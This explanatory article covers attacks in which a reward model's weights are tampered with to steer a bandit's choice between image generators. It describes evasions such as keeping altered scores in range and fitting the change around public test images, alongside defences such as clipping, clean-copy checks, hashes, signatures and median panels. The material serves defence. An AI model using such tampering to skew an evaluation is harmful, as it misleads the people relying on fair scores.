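The learner can also clip extreme scores. Wei and colleagues point out that a reward far outside the normal range is very probably corrupt, and that the learner can move it to the edge of the range. If the studio raises every score below −3 to −3, UCB returns to A after about 190 rounds instead of not choosing it again in all 1,000. Clipping would change only about 1 in 740 of B's honest scores.

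Attackers can avoid such outliers, though they may have to change the weights more. Ding and colleagues assume that an attacker who wants to remain undetected keeps every reward within its normal range. Against UCB, a weight attacker could let the bandit sample A 50 times in 1,000 rounds. The norm of δ then doubles to 0.29, but the score of each of A's images falls by only about 1.3. An attack on explore-then-commit needs no such adjustment, because its score changes of about 0.5 are well within the ordinary variation between images.

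The studio can detect even these small shifts if it has a clean copy of the reward model. It can score the same image with both models, which removes the variation between images. If the model is unchanged, the two scores will match apart from tiny rounding errors. A δ of norm 0.050 changes the score of a typical new image by about 0.04, so a single image would usually be enough to detect it.

Publishing a set of test images with their correct scores is a weaker substitute for a clean copy. An attacker who knows the test images can choose δ so that δ·x is zero for each one, which leaves their scores unchanged. With 1,000 features and 50 test images, this constraint makes the shortest δ only about 3% longer, because 950 independent directions remain. The studio should therefore keep its test images private.

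### File hashes and model signing

If the studio knows what the original file was, it can detect tampering by comparing hashes, without scoring any images. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called its hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Any change to the stored weights, however small δ is, gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one.

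A matching hash proves that the studio's file is identical to the one used to compute the published hash, but it doesn't show who computed that hash. An attacker who can replace the model on a web page may also be able to replace the hash beside it. The studio should get the hash from a separate source, or record the hash of a trusted version when it first obtains one and compare the hash of every later download with that record.

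To create a digital signature, the publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved exactly this file. The studio still has to know that the public key belongs to the right publisher, because an impostor can sign a tampered model with their own key.

| Who alters the weights | Hash from a trusted separate source | Signature checked with the right key |
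|---|---|---|
| Someone who intercepts the download | Detects the change | Detects the change |
| Someone who replaces the file in the repository | Detects the change | Detects the change |
| Someone who has stolen the signing key | Detects it if the hash dates from before the change | Does not detect it |
| The publisher, before release | Does not detect it | Does not detect it |

Neither method helps when the publisher is the attacker, because hashes and signatures show only where a file came from and that it has not changed since, not whether its scores are fair. The publisher computes the hash from the altered weights and signs them with a genuine key, so every check passes. There may also be no clean copy for comparison, because only the publisher ever had w.

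Harmless changes also make a hash check fail. For example, users often convert weights to a format with fewer digits. Converting to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changes a weight vector by about 0.2% of its length, while the attacks on a single comparison changed it by 5% with 1,000 features and 1.6% with 10,000. In addition, nothing aligns the rounding errors with D. It is safest to check the hash of the original file before converting the weights.

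### Several reward models

A studio that can't trust any single publisher could use several reward models. Hosseini and colleagues did not test this defence. How much it would help depends on how the studio combines the models' scores.

Averaging several scorers gives limited protection. Suppose three linear scorers use the same scale and agree on the gap between A and B, and an attacker alters one of them. That scorer supplies a third of each average, so the attacker has to shift its comparison three times as far. With 1,000 features and five images per arm, the required norm of the change rises from 0.050 to 0.15. With 10,000 features it is only 0.047, because the growth in dimension cancels the benefit of the extra scorers.

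Taking the median of the three scores for each image is safer, because the median always lies between the two honest scores. At worst, the attacker can give every image from A the lower of its two honest scores and every image from B the higher, which shifts the comparison by the average disagreement between the honest scorers. The attack can therefore succeed only if that average is at least as large as the gap between A and B, however large δ is. The disagreement may well be that large when the two generators are closely matched.

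The studio could also run a separate bandit for each scorer and take a majority vote. One altered scorer can't outvote two unaltered ones that agree on a generator, but unaltered scorers often measure different things. For example, LAION's aesthetic predictor and ImageReward may score different generators highest even without tampering.

Both methods also require the scorers to be independent. LAION's first aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore and PickScore all build on CLIP. If a studio runs all three on one tampered copy of CLIP, the attacker can influence all three scores, and neither the median nor the vote offers the protection described above. Scorers from different publishers, built on different base models, would be harder to corrupt together. Nobody appears to have measured how large δ must be to defeat such a panel.
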